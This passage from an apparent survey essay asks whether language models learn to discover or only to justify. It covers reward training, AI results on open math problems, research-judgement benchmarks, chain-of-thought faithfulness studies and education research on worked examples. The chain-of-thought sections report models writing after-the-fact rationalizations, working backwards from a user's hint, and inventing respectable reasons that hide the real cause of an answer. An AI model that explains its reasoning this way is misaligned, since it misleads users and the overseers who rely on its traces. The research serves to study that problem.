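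A larger Qwen model had rewritten those pages as questions, thoughts and answers. It also rewrote the pages with few of the behaviours in this format, so the format can't explain the gap, though the rewriting may have made the behaviours more explicit than in the original pages. The experiments also used only small models and one simple game, and they don't show where Qwen's behaviours came from.

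There is evidence that such habits can appear during pretraining. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested models at intermediate points in their pretraining by giving them reasoning that leads to a wrong answer and measuring whether they could still solve the problem. It consistently found this kind of reflection before any reward training. Recovering from a planted mistake is easier than deciding that one's own approach is hopeless, so this ability is only part of what search requires.

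### Does reward create abilities or select them?

On one account, reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to do what it could already do, because training can't reward a solution until the model produces it in one of its attempts. The small Llama model that Xiang and colleagues trained on worked solutions fits this account, since it could often produce a correct answer that wasn't its first choice.

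*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reward improves a model on small sub-tasks it can already sometimes solve, and that the model can then combine them into long solutions it did not produce before.

A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently. The probability of a complete solution is then 0.6²⁰, or about one in 27,000, so a thousand attempts would probably all fail. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, about 36% of attempts at the hard problem succeed.

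In this example, training selected steps the model could already take, but it effectively created the ability to produce the whole solution. Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as an ability, and the rest is empirical. If a problem requires a step that the model never takes, neither practice on easier problems that don't use that step nor any number of attempts at the hard problem will help.

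Gandhi and colleagues' results fit better with the idea that reward selects existing behaviors, since the untreated Llama rarely backtracked and reward did little to change that. But their Llama trained for only 250 steps on one game, while R1-Zero, which started from a far larger base model, trained for 10,400. A longer or more varied run might have given Llama more chances to backtrack by accident.

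### Open problems

Training on questions with known answers might produce a model that is good only at such questions. In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) notes that this result didn't necessarily mean AI would make important advances in research, because olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers.

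It did make those strides within about a year. The most famous example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder reports that AI models and people relying heavily on them had solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems. Of the 372 results, 63% are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Each took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that almost all of them came from a single agent and a single prompt. Only 78 are counterexamples, the kind of result that blind trial would be most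 likely to find. The rest mostly prove or disprove general statements by argument.

The problems were open, so the model could not have copied these solutions from the literature, but it could use the literature's methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognizes a favourite trick: replacing a manifold (a space that looks flat from close up) with an object from another field, ergodic theory. Sauer had used the trick in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended it. OpenAI's model used it to solve two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart".

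The published papers contained the trick but not the fact that it would work on those two problems, which the model had to find out. This is what one would expect if models learn useful moves from finished papers and learn elsewhere how to look for places to use them. Reward is a plausible source of this ability to search, but the results can't isolate its effect. In its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, a model that has helped to solve open problems, OpenAI credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

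Seeing the failed attempts would help, but Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the 372 results come with the prompts and a compressed summary of what the model tried. For an earlier set of ten results, the model found the arguments and people then prepared them as manuscripts with its help, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The search would have cost roughly $2,000 in tokens at the prices of an existing model. Readers of such a manuscript again get the justification without the discovery, even though a computer could have recorded the whole search.

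### Research with and without a score

Trial and reward suits mathematics unusually well because a proof either works or doesn't. Most research also requires someone to decide which experiment to run next, what a result means and whether a project is worth starting. Two benchmarks from 2026 test different parts of this judgement, and models do well on only one.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight machine learning problems, such as choosing pretraining data. The model proposed an experiment, a fixed coding agent ran it and reported a score, and the model decided what to try next. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics chip. They recruited 24 human experts to do the same and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each task. A model's multiplier measures how much faster it reached a score than the expert did, so a model that needed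 20 hours where the expert needed 40 has a multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for originality in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most of the more efficient runs ended in a new combination of published methods, and a few changed one of the methods structurally. None contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts did not invent anything either. About 72% of their submissions were combinations, 20% were standard recipes and 8% had a modified component. Forty hours on a set problem may not be a good test of invention, so the models' results don't necessarily show a limit on what trial and reward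 can do.

The transcripts show that Claude Fable 5.1 was weak at judging results. The strongest human experts measured how much a score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. The model rarely repeated an experiment or abandoned an idea partway through, unless the code had a bug. This was partly because it bundled several training runs into each experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

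*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge research proposals before any experiment is run. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and predicts which one experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 chose correctly on 60% of the 92 pairs, and every other model scored within the range of chance. Human experts score an estimated 77%. With its reasoning effort set to low, Fable 5 scored 48%.

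| | TasteVal | TASTE |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Run a series of experiments on a given problem | Choose between two written proposals |
| Feedback | A score after each scored experiment | None |
| Standard of success | Measured performance on hidden test data | Researchers' preferences |
| Best model | 2.3 times as efficient as the expert | 60%, against 77% for experts |

A model in TasteVal can try something, measure it and revise, which is close to what outcome-based training rewards. In TASTE, it has to judge work that nobody has carried out, without feedback on its reasoning. The researchers' preferences are also a less reliable standard than a measured score. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 77% when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which a researcher was confident after discussion and saw a clear difference in quality.

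Some of the models' errors on TASTE may also come from their training to follow instructions. They favoured proposals that answered the question at the top of the page, despite instructions in the scoring guide not to focus on that. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

The two benchmarks differ in subject and format, so comparing their scores directly doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn ran a cleaner test by hiding the scoring method on four of their tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts could see the scores, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with people under the same conditions.

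### Whether a missing record prevents discovery

Models trained largely on finished text, and then on their own attempts, have solved math problems that had been open for decades. So the strongest version of the claim, that models can't discover things because their training text leaves out how people discovered them, is false.

The missing record of discovery might still make models worse at decisions that finished text rarely shows and that no program can score quickly, such as which problem to take on or when to drop an approach. The scores on TASTE fit this, and so does the work on the Grothendieck constant, where people had to redirect the system. But a shortage of rewards for such decisions would explain both results equally well. On TasteVal, Opus 5.5 beat the experts at choosing experiments when it could see the scores, which leaves less of a weakness for the missing record to explain.

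A model may also need to see some recorded search before reward training can work. Gandhi and colleagues' small Llama model made little progress on the game Countdown without it. The model improved after training on 8.3 million tokens of recorded search, less than a millionth of what DeepSeek's base model was trained on. But Countdown is much easier than research, and Llama got those tokens in concentrated form just before the reward training, not scattered across the web.

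## The view that model traces are themselves justifications

On the fourth view, a model's trace is itself a justification. Even a model that has learned to search has to write its trace in words, and it learned to write from people. Much of what people write about their reasoning defends a conclusion they had already reached. The trace looks like the working that led to the answer, but the model may have chosen the answer before it started writing.

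Training by trial and reward doesn't rule this out, because it scores only the answer.

### Learning what an explanation looks like

Suppose the training text includes the sentence "8051 is 83 × 97, because it is 90² − 7²". A model has to predict both the factors and the reason, but the reason only has to be the one a person would give. The model could remember the factors from a table and still learn that a difference of two squares usually follows "because" in such sentences.

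A model can better predict the first line of a proof, including details like the 7 in min(1, ε/7), if it has already worked out how the proof ends. Training on finished proofs may therefore also favour models that get the result first and write the steps second. This is only an argument about what would help prediction, and the effect could be small.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave an early version of this view in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, and reordered the options in the examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models often chose (A) on the new questions too. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), the models' explanations never mentioned the reordering. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason, describes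 those explanations as logical-sounding inventions that hid the real cause of the answers.

Turpin and colleagues suggested several reasons why the explanations in their experiment left out a cause of the models' answers. One is that models learn from explanations written by people, which often omit important causes and can misdescribe the writer's own thinking. (Psychologists call it confabulation when people sincerely give false reasons for what they did.) Another is that nothing in a model's training directly rewards accurate reports of its own reasons. A third is that later training on human ratings may favour explanations that merely look good to the raters. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these reasons, and only the first concerns the text that models learn from.

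### How a model adds 36 and 59

Simple addition gives a clear example of an explanation that doesn't match the computation. In 2025, Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. Two paths work in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

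When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such hints. Schoolbooks often explain carrying, but few describe combining a rough estimate with a last digit.

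Other models also seem to add in ways that schoolbooks don't teach. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix. The researchers propose that the models add using the Clock algorithm, which resembles turning a dial. On a dial with ten marks, for example, moving 6 marks from zero and then another 9 ends at 5, the last digit of 36 + 59.

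The addition case is limited because Claude's explanation about carrying isn't a trace. Claude gave it only when asked, after it had already answered. If Claude had written out the carrying before answering, it could have read the 15 back and used it, and the same words might have been accurate. Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

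The company did find one misleading trace that came before the answer. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user had suggested that the answer was 4. In its trace, Claude gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied by 5 to get 4. The correct cosine is about 0.76 in radians or 0.92 in degrees. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* explains that the model had worked backwards from the hint to find an intermediate value that would give 4.

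Without a hint, Claude sometimes reported running a calculation that the researchers found no sign of. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a test set for unfaithful traces, separates post-hoc reasoning from spurious reasoning chains, whose steps look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer. But when Claude needed the square root of 0.64, its trace was faithful, and the researchers could see it working out the square root of 64 internally.

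### Testing whether the answer came first

Asking a model whether it already knew the answer would only produce another explanation. Researchers use four other tests:

- They decode the answer, by training a probe to predict it from the model's internal activity before the reasoning starts.
- They steer the model, by changing that activity and seeing whether the answer changes too.
- They cut the trace short and make the model answer without the rest.
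- They edit a step, usually by adding a mistake, and see whether the answer follows the mistake.

For the last test, suppose a model multiplies 47 by 86 by writing 47 × 80 = 3760 and 47 × 6 = 282, then adding them to get 4042. A researcher changes the 282 to 292. If the model now answers 4052, it is using the written number. If it still answers 4042, it may have had the answer before writing the steps, or it may have corrected the error. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes cases in which models made an error in a written step and later corrected for it without writing the correction down. An unchanged answer is therefore ambiguous unless other tests support one explanation over the other.

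### Answers that exist before the trace

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran all of these tests on five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered four types of question, each with two possible answers: whether a statement contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether a behavior is acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the model's internal activity at the final colon.

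This activity is a long list of numbers at each layer of the model. For each type of question, the researchers took 500 training examples and computed

w = average activity before a "yes" answer − average activity before a "no" answer

They then scored new questions by how closely the activity pointed in the direction of w. They judged the probe by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a question the model will answer "yes" than to one it will answer "no". Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

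The results for Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the five models, show a clear pattern:

| Question | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | AUC before the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Acceptable behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausible sports sentences | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe could predict the answer almost perfectly before the model wrote anything when the trace added nothing to accuracy, and it did worst when the trace helped most. For logical deduction, the probe's AUC for the other four models was between 0.688 and 0.778. One would expect this if the models did some of the deduction while writing.

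Cox and colleagues then replaced the reasoning in correct responses with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, this changed no more than 20% of the answers. But when they replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. The models didn't need their own reasoning to answer those questions, so an answer can exist before the trace and still be changed by it.

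To steer a model, the researchers added a multiple of w to its activations at every token it wrote. In one example, the model had correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi to be implausible. With steering, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and changed its answer. In other cases it wrote true premises and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them. Steering with w always changed more answers than an equally large push in a random direction, so the size of the push alone doesn't explain the effect.

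The false claim about Messi is a good example of a justification written to fit an answer, but Cox and colleagues had used steering to force that answer on the model. The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have affected that answer directly. They acknowledge this, and suggest that the probe picks up general ideas, such as "implausible", which happen to settle the question. In the one reasoning model they tried, probes predicted the answer with some success, but steering rarely changed it.

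### Steps that leave the answer where it was

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compares when a model commits to an answer with when its trace states it. The researchers gave nine models problems from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, planning and science. At each step, they measured the probability that the model's internal state gave to the correct answer, and counted the model as committed if this was above 0.3. They also checked whether the text had already stated the answer. The two measures agreed on an average of 61.9% of steps.

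Agreement varied far more between tasks than between models. Llama 3.1 8B reached 91.4% on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems with an explicit structure, while Qwen2.5-32B reached only 4.4% on the planning problems in ProsQA.

The researchers sorted about 168,000 mismatches into five overlapping types. The most common, at 58.0%, was what they call a confabulated step, in which the model keeps writing but the probability of the answer barely moves. Two tests suggest that these steps contribute little to the answer. When the researchers cut a trace at one of them, the model's accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than when they cut it at a random step. When they replaced the text of these steps, accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered accuracy more.

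The researchers found that 85% of the confabulated steps occurred without what they call premature convergence, where the model settles on the answer at least two steps before writing it. The figures therefore don't support reading the 58.0% as the share of cases in which a model knew the answer long before stating it. The method also tracks only the correct answer, so it is less informative about models that settle early on a wrong one.

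In the nine-model study, the timing of the text and the internal answer tended to match less well on tasks where traces improved accuracy more, with a correlation of −0.42. This seems to conflict with the result from Cox and colleagues, whose probes did worst where the trace helped most, but the two studies measured different things. Cox and colleagues checked for an answer before the trace began, while a mismatch in timing can arise at any step and in either direction. The planning problems also account for much of the correlation. On those problems, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output got 98.3% of the answers right, with a timing agreement of only 32.9%.

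### Steps that look important

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* asks which steps change where a trace ends up. After each step, the researchers had the model write 50 new continuations, and counted how many reached the same final answer as the original. The importance of a step is the difference it makes:

importance = share reaching that answer after the step − share reaching it before the step

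In one geometry problem, the model wrote twice that it might have made an error. The first time, it wrote that it would recheck the problem setup, and the share of continuations that reached its final answer stayed the same. Later, it wrote that it would recheck the coordinates of a point A. That check exposed a wrong sign, and the share rose from about 52% to about 94%. The two sentences are too similar in wording to show which one mattered.

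Steps that matter this much are rare. For a small Qwen model with its long-reasoning mode turned off, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed the share by more than 10 percentage points. Other language models were poor at spotting these steps. The best one not trained for the task scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the measurement noise. Models trained for it reached about half of that maximum on responses with wrong answers, but only 10–20% of it on responses with correct ones.

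The same study also tested the kind of hint that Turpin and colleagues had used, giving a small reasoning model 100 stories in which people asked whether they were in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the model's responses contained at least one important step. When the prompt suggested an answer, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the suggestion 95% of the time. In most of the responses to hinted prompts, the hint had in effect decided the answer, and the reasoning had little effect on it.

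But a step can be unimportant by this measure and still be necessary. In the multiplication example, nearly every continuation would work out that 47 × 6 is 282, so writing it down barely changes which answer the model is likely to reach. The model may still need the written number to finish the calculation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* makes the same point about evaluating a logical expression. The 1.8% figure therefore doesn't mean that the other 98.2% of steps were unnecessary.

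### Traces that do the work

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) on when traces are faithful. They distinguish traces that rationalize an answer from traces that compute it. If a problem is too long to solve without written intermediate results, the model has no finished answer to justify when it starts writing.

In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave models logic puzzles in which five items each take a different one of five values. A list of exclusions, such as "E1 is not in V2", leaves two, four or six correct solutions. Even when a model is certain to solve the puzzle, which solution it will give may still be undetermined, so researchers can watch an answer form.

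For 24 puzzles with four or six solutions, the researchers cut each model's reasoning at every tenth of its length and had the model finish it 16 times from each cut. They measured the share of these completions that ended with the model's original solution. For the typical puzzle, this share first reached 90% between 40% and 80% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the model and the number of solutions. Around the point where the model first tried something out, as in "Suppose E4 = V2", the share rose by 11 percentage points for one model, 18 for another and 44 for the third.

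So in these puzzles the models mostly settled on a solution while writing. The written reasoning also seems to have been necessary, because the share of valid solutions fell by 57 to 86 percentage points when Hou and Tang made the models answer at once. That test also supplied the start of the answer and allowed only 48 tokens, which may account for some of the drop. Hou and Tang describe their analysis of how commitment builds as exploratory, and they don't claim that the written steps are the computation itself.

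They also found weak evidence that the length of the reasoning reflects the amount of search. For each puzzle, they counted the dead ends that a standard search procedure would hit before finding the model's solution. For two of the three models, the reasoning was about 2% longer for each extra dead end. This is hard to explain if the model only writes a justification once it has an answer.

Text in a trace can also change an answer that would otherwise be almost certain. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Albert Einstein and other obvious choices appeared in over 99% of the lists. The researchers then inserted a sentence at the start of the model's trace giving a reason to leave out the obvious choice. When the reason was absurd,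 such as hatred of humans, the obvious choice appeared in only 8% of lists from the two Qwen models and 26% from DeepSeek-R1.

When the researchers asked why the obvious choice was missing, the models rarely gave the reason that appeared in their traces. They mentioned the absurd reason in 1.0%, 5.1% and 17.9% of cases. They mentioned milder reasons more often, in one model's case 70.9% of the time. Otherwise they made up a more respectable reason, such as wanting a list with a range of fields. As in the addition case, these later explanations were wrong, but here the trace contained the actual cause.

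This experiment refutes the strongest form of the view, that a trace is only commentary with no effect on the answer. It doesn't show that the sentences a model writes for itself have the same influence, since the researchers chose sentences that would have a large effect. The models that Cox and colleagues tested also followed wrong reasoning about anachronisms, though they could answer without any reasoning.

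Some traces that look like rationalizations may just be incomplete. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that an explanation in words is compressed and that nobody trains models to report every internal step. If a hint and real knowledge both favour answer C, a model might write down only the knowledge. The trace then omits one cause, but the cause it gives may be real. Tests that only check whether the model mentions the hint count this as unfaithful.

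A single trace can also contain both discovery and justification. A model might work out an answer over ten lines and then explain the settled answer in another five. Only the last five would be a justification, like the printed limit proof that follows the scratch work.

### Did human explanations cause this?

Even when a model settles on its answer early, it may not have learned to do so from human text. Cox and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. If a model is already confident, working everything out again wastes effort, and if its reasoning then goes wrong, it may do better to keep its first answer. A model could learn this from any training that rewards correct answers, even if it had never read a justification. Easy questions alone would produce some of the effect, because a model that can answer immediately has its answer before it writes any trace.

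Later training can also change the pattern. The nine-model study compared three Qwen2.5 models with versions trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. In the largest pair, confabulated steps fell from 57.6% to 37.4% of mismatches, and strong disagreements between the internal answer and the text rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. These models shared the same pretraining, so the difference must come from what happened afterwards, and the comparison can't measure the effect of the pretraining text.

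An experiment that varied the training text could test whether human-style justification causes models to commit to answers early. Researchers could train several small models from scratch on the same problems and answers, with explanations of the same length. In one version of the text, the explanations would record the steps that produced each answer, in order and including wrong turns. In another, a writer who already knew the answers would write the explanations. Other versions would mix the two kinds. After identical later training, the researchers would use probes and shortened traces to test all the models for early answers on the same new problems. If human-style justification is the cause, early commitment should become more common as the share of after-the-fact explanations rises, even among equally accurate models.

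Computer-generated problems would suit this best, because a program can record its own search exactly. The comparison would need to account for accuracy, since a model that is better at the problems will more often have an answer ready before it starts writing. A first test could avoid new training by using models like those of Kim, Luo and colleagues, who trained one copy of a model on responses written with the solution in view and another on unaided responses. The test would compare how early the two copies settle on their answers, though it would cover only later training, not pretraining.

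Researchers could test Anthropic's suggestion more directly with addition. They could train one group of models on text that explains sums by carrying, and another on text that explains them by combining a rough estimate with the last digit. Both groups would also practise the same sums without any explanation. The researchers would then examine how each model adds internally and ask it to describe its method. If the descriptions followed the training text while the internal method stayed the same, the models would have learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. If the internal method changed as well, the explanations would have taught the models something about how to add.

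## Whether people learn problem solving from finished solutions

Students also learn from worked solutions, and researchers have spent decades testing how much this teaches them about problem solving. Beginners often learn more from reading a finished solution than from looking for one themselves, so the results don't all favour showing students more of the search.

### Pólya's question

George Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945) begins with a complaint from his own student days. He could follow the solutions in lectures and books, but he kept wondering how anyone could have invented them. He thought teachers should answer that question, and he divided problem solving into four phases:

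1. Understand the problem. What is unknown, and what is given?
2. Devise a plan, perhaps by recalling a related problem.
3. Carry out the plan and check each step.
4. Look back. Is the result right, and would the method work elsewhere?

A textbook solution mostly shows the third of Pólya's four phases, carrying out the plan. Pólya wanted to teach heuristics, which are rules of thumb for the other phases, such as working backwards or trying a special case. He compared problem solving to swimming, which people learn by imitation and practice. He therefore thought teachers should work through problems in front of the class, asking questions that students could learn to ask themselves.

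Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematician who turned to studying education, thought Pólya had described good problem solvers accurately but had not told students enough to copy them. In Schoenfeld (1992), in *Learning to Think Mathematically*, one of the examples is the advice to try special cases. Suppose the task is to find a formula for

1/2! + 2/3! + 3/4! + … + n/(n + 1)!

Here a special case means a small value of n. The first three sums are 1/2, 5/6 and 23/24, which suggests the formula 1 − 1/(n + 1)!. Now suppose the task is to find how reversing the order of a polynomial's coefficients changes its roots. This problem has no n to set to 1, and a polynomial picked at random may have awkward roots, so the useful special cases are polynomials that factor easily. The roots of x² − 5x + 6 are 2 and 3, and the roots of 6x² − 5x + 1 are 1/2 and 1/3, so the roots turn into their reciprocals.

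The same advice means different things in the two problems. Schoenfeld concluded that each of Pólya's heuristics is a label for a family of narrower strategies, and that students need to learn each strategy separately, including when to use it.

### Twenty minutes on the wrong track

Schoenfeld also recorded people working on unfamiliar problems, usually students in pairs who had about twenty minutes. He divided each session into episodes, stretches of time spent on one kind of activity: reading, analysing, exploring, planning, implementing or verifying. He drew each session as a timeline, with one row per activity. Talk is an incomplete record of thought, but drawing the timeline only requires knowing roughly what people were doing and when they switched.

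One pair of students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and explored it until time ran out. When Schoenfeld asked how the approach would have helped, they couldn't say. About 60% of the attempts in his collection of more than a hundred recordings of high school and college students followed this pattern.

A mathematician, by contrast, spent more than half of his time making sense of a difficult two-part problem, and moved back and forth between activities. On the timeline, Schoenfeld marked the many points where the mathematician commented on how the work was going. The mathematician had fewer of the relevant facts at hand than most of the students and came up with plenty of bad ideas, but he dropped those ideas and solved the problem, which most of the students failed to do.

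So at least some of the students' trouble came from continuing with a procedure because they never stopped to ask whether it was working, rather than from a lack of mathematical knowledge. A finished solution gives no practice at checking whether an approach is working, since every step in it works.

Schoenfeld designed a college course around the problem. Students worked in small groups while he walked around and asked them three questions: what exactly are you doing, why are you doing it, and how will it help? Early in the term they usually had no answer. They learned to expect the questions and in time began discussing them without him.

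After the course, one pair still started badly. They made an unjustified assumption, noticed it after a few minutes, and then spent over eight minutes on calculations for another bad approach. They stopped, agreed that it wasn't working, started again and solved the problem. By the end of the course, students stuck to a single approach in fewer than 20% of attempts.

The fall from 60% to under 20% is large, but the 60% comes from a broad collection of students and the lower figure from people who had taken Schoenfeld's course. He also taught the course and analysed the recordings himself. The course combined demonstrations, group work, many problems and constant questioning, so the recordings can't show which of these mattered. They do show that students can learn to monitor their own work.

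*Cognitive Apprenticeship*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers, argues in Pólya's terms that ordinary teaching hides experts' reasoning and strategies from students. It cites Schoenfeld's finding that students solving mathematics problems rely on what they know about standard textbook problems.

### When reading beats solving

In 1985, John Sweller and Graham Cooper found that students learned more school algebra by reading solutions than by solving problems themselves. The reverse should be true if finished solutions hide the important part.

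Four of Sweller and Cooper's five experiments compared ordinary practice with studying worked examples, which are problems with their solutions written out. One group studied examples paired with similar problems to solve, while the other solved all the problems unaided. Both groups then took the same test without any examples. The students who had studied examples solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. In the fifth experiment, both groups had the same study time. According to Matuschak's notes on the paper, *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving*, the examples group in that experiment took about half as long on similar test problems and made a fifth as many errors.

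Researchers call this the worked-example effect. In Sweller's explanation, a beginner who has no method for a problem compares the current state with the goal and looks for any move that reduces the difference. This can produce an answer, but the search takes up so much working memory that little is left for noticing what kind of problem it was. A student reading a solution doesn't have to search, so they can study the pattern.

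The benefit did not extend to test problems with a different structure. For example, a worked solution might solve (a + b)/c = d for a by multiplying by c and then subtracting b, which gives a = cd − b. Given a/c + b = d, a student who copies the first step without thinking may write a + b = cd and get the same answer. The correct answer is a = c(d − b), because b has to be subtracted first or multiplied by c as well. The student can make this mistake because the worked solution shows the two steps but not what about the equation makes their order work.

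Later research has confirmed the basic effect. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 55 studies of students from elementary school to college. The average effect was 0.48 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who used worked examples would score higher than about 68% of the comparison group.

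Some of this advantage may come from how little help the comparison groups get. Reed, Corbett and colleagues (2012) compared worked examples with practice on a computer tutor that gives hints. Some students alternated between studying examples and solving problems with the tutor, while the others solved all the problems with it. Both groups later did equally well at constructing equations, both right away and on a delayed test with new kinds of problems, but studying examples saved time.

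The effect also fades as students improve, and can reverse. *Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) connects this to a theory of how people acquire a skill. Examples help most at the beginning, when learners solve a problem by analogy with an example they remember. Learners then form general rules that they can put into words. They need long practice to apply the rules quickly and without much attention, and eventually they remember the solutions to many problems directly.

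Worked examples can help beginners but be less useful than practice for students who already know the method. These students gain nothing from another explanation, but they still have to read it and match it to what they know. Solving the problem would be better practice. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect, and it means that neither examples nor practice is better for all students.

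### Students who supply the missing reasons

*Self-Explanations* (Chi, Bassok and colleagues, 1989) examined what students do while they read a worked example. The study used three examples on Newton's laws from a standard physics textbook. In one, a block hangs from a string tied to two other strings fixed above it. The solution treats the knot as the body but gives no reason for doing so.

The solution chooses the knot as the body because all three strings pull on it. The knot is at rest, so the horizontal and vertical forces on it must each balance, which gives two equations for the tensions in the two upper strings. With those strings at 30° and 45° to the horizontal, the tensions are about 0.73 and 0.90 times the block's weight. Someone who chose the block as the body would learn only that the lower string carries the whole weight. A student who doesn't work out why the knot was chosen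 can repeat the solution but won't know what to choose in the next problem.

Eight students took part, and none had taken college physics. They studied the earlier chapters until they could answer questions on them, then talked aloud while studying the examples. Afterwards they solved 12 problems modelled on the examples and 7 harder ones from the end of the chapter. Chi and colleagues split them into a better and a worse half by their scores:

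| Average per student | Better four | Worse four |
|---|---|---|
| Problems like the examples, score | 96% | 62% |
| Harder chapter problems, score | 68% | 30% |
| Time spent on each example | 13 minutes | 7.4 minutes |
| Explanations of the physics, per example | 15.9 | 4.3 |
| Explanations based on Newton's laws, per example | 4.75 | 0.7 |

The better students mostly supplied what the text had left out, explaining why a step was allowed, what followed from it or what it was for. When the solution to another example placed its axes along a slope, one of them explained that this choice leaves fewer forces to split into components. More than a third of the worse students' explanations only described the diagram in words.

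Neither talkativeness nor prior knowledge of Newton's laws explains the difference between the better and weaker students. The two groups said about as much while solving problems. When Chi and colleagues asked the students to state the three laws before they studied the examples, both groups gave an average of 5.5 of 12 components.

Still, this study had only eight people, grouped after the fact, and can't show that explaining caused the better scores. Atkinson and colleagues report similar differences in a later study by Alexander Renkl, who found two successful styles. Some students explained the principles behind the steps, and others tried to predict the next step before reading it and then checked. Most used neither style and read passively.

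If explaining does help, asking students to explain should improve their learning. *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (Lombrozo, 2024) cites experiments in which prompts to explain improved learning, most of all on problems that went beyond the material. But Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples had a smaller effect in studies that added such prompts. Those studies may have differed in other ways, and a prompt can't guarantee a good explanation. A student who doesn't see why the knot matters may give a poor reason when asked, or waste time looking for a good one.

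Another approach is to leave gaps in the example. In an experiment that Atkinson and colleagues describe, students filled in missing parts of a solution and then saw the right answer. This improved their explanations and their performance on new kinds of problems. An earlier experiment found no difference between complete and incomplete examples, though it had a different purpose.

### Printing the reasons

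Printing the reasons in the example would be simpler. Ordinary worked examples give only the steps, but those that Tamara van Gog and her colleagues call process-oriented also explain how to choose the steps and why they work.

*Effects of Process-Oriented Worked Examples on Troubleshooting Transfer Performance* (Van Gog, Paas and van Merrienboer, 2006) tested this with 61 Dutch vocational students learning to find faults in simulated electrical circuits. One circuit had a 12-volt source and three parallel branches with resistors of 6,000, 6,000 and 3,000 ohms. By Ohm's law, the branches should carry 2, 2 and 4 milliamps, for a total of 8. The meters showed 2, 2 and almost nothing in the branches, and a total of 4. In the worked solution, the fault was an open third resistor, one that no longer conducted. The process-oriented version also included the reasoning that almost no current in one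 branch points to a break in that branch, while almost no current anywhere points to a break outside the branches.

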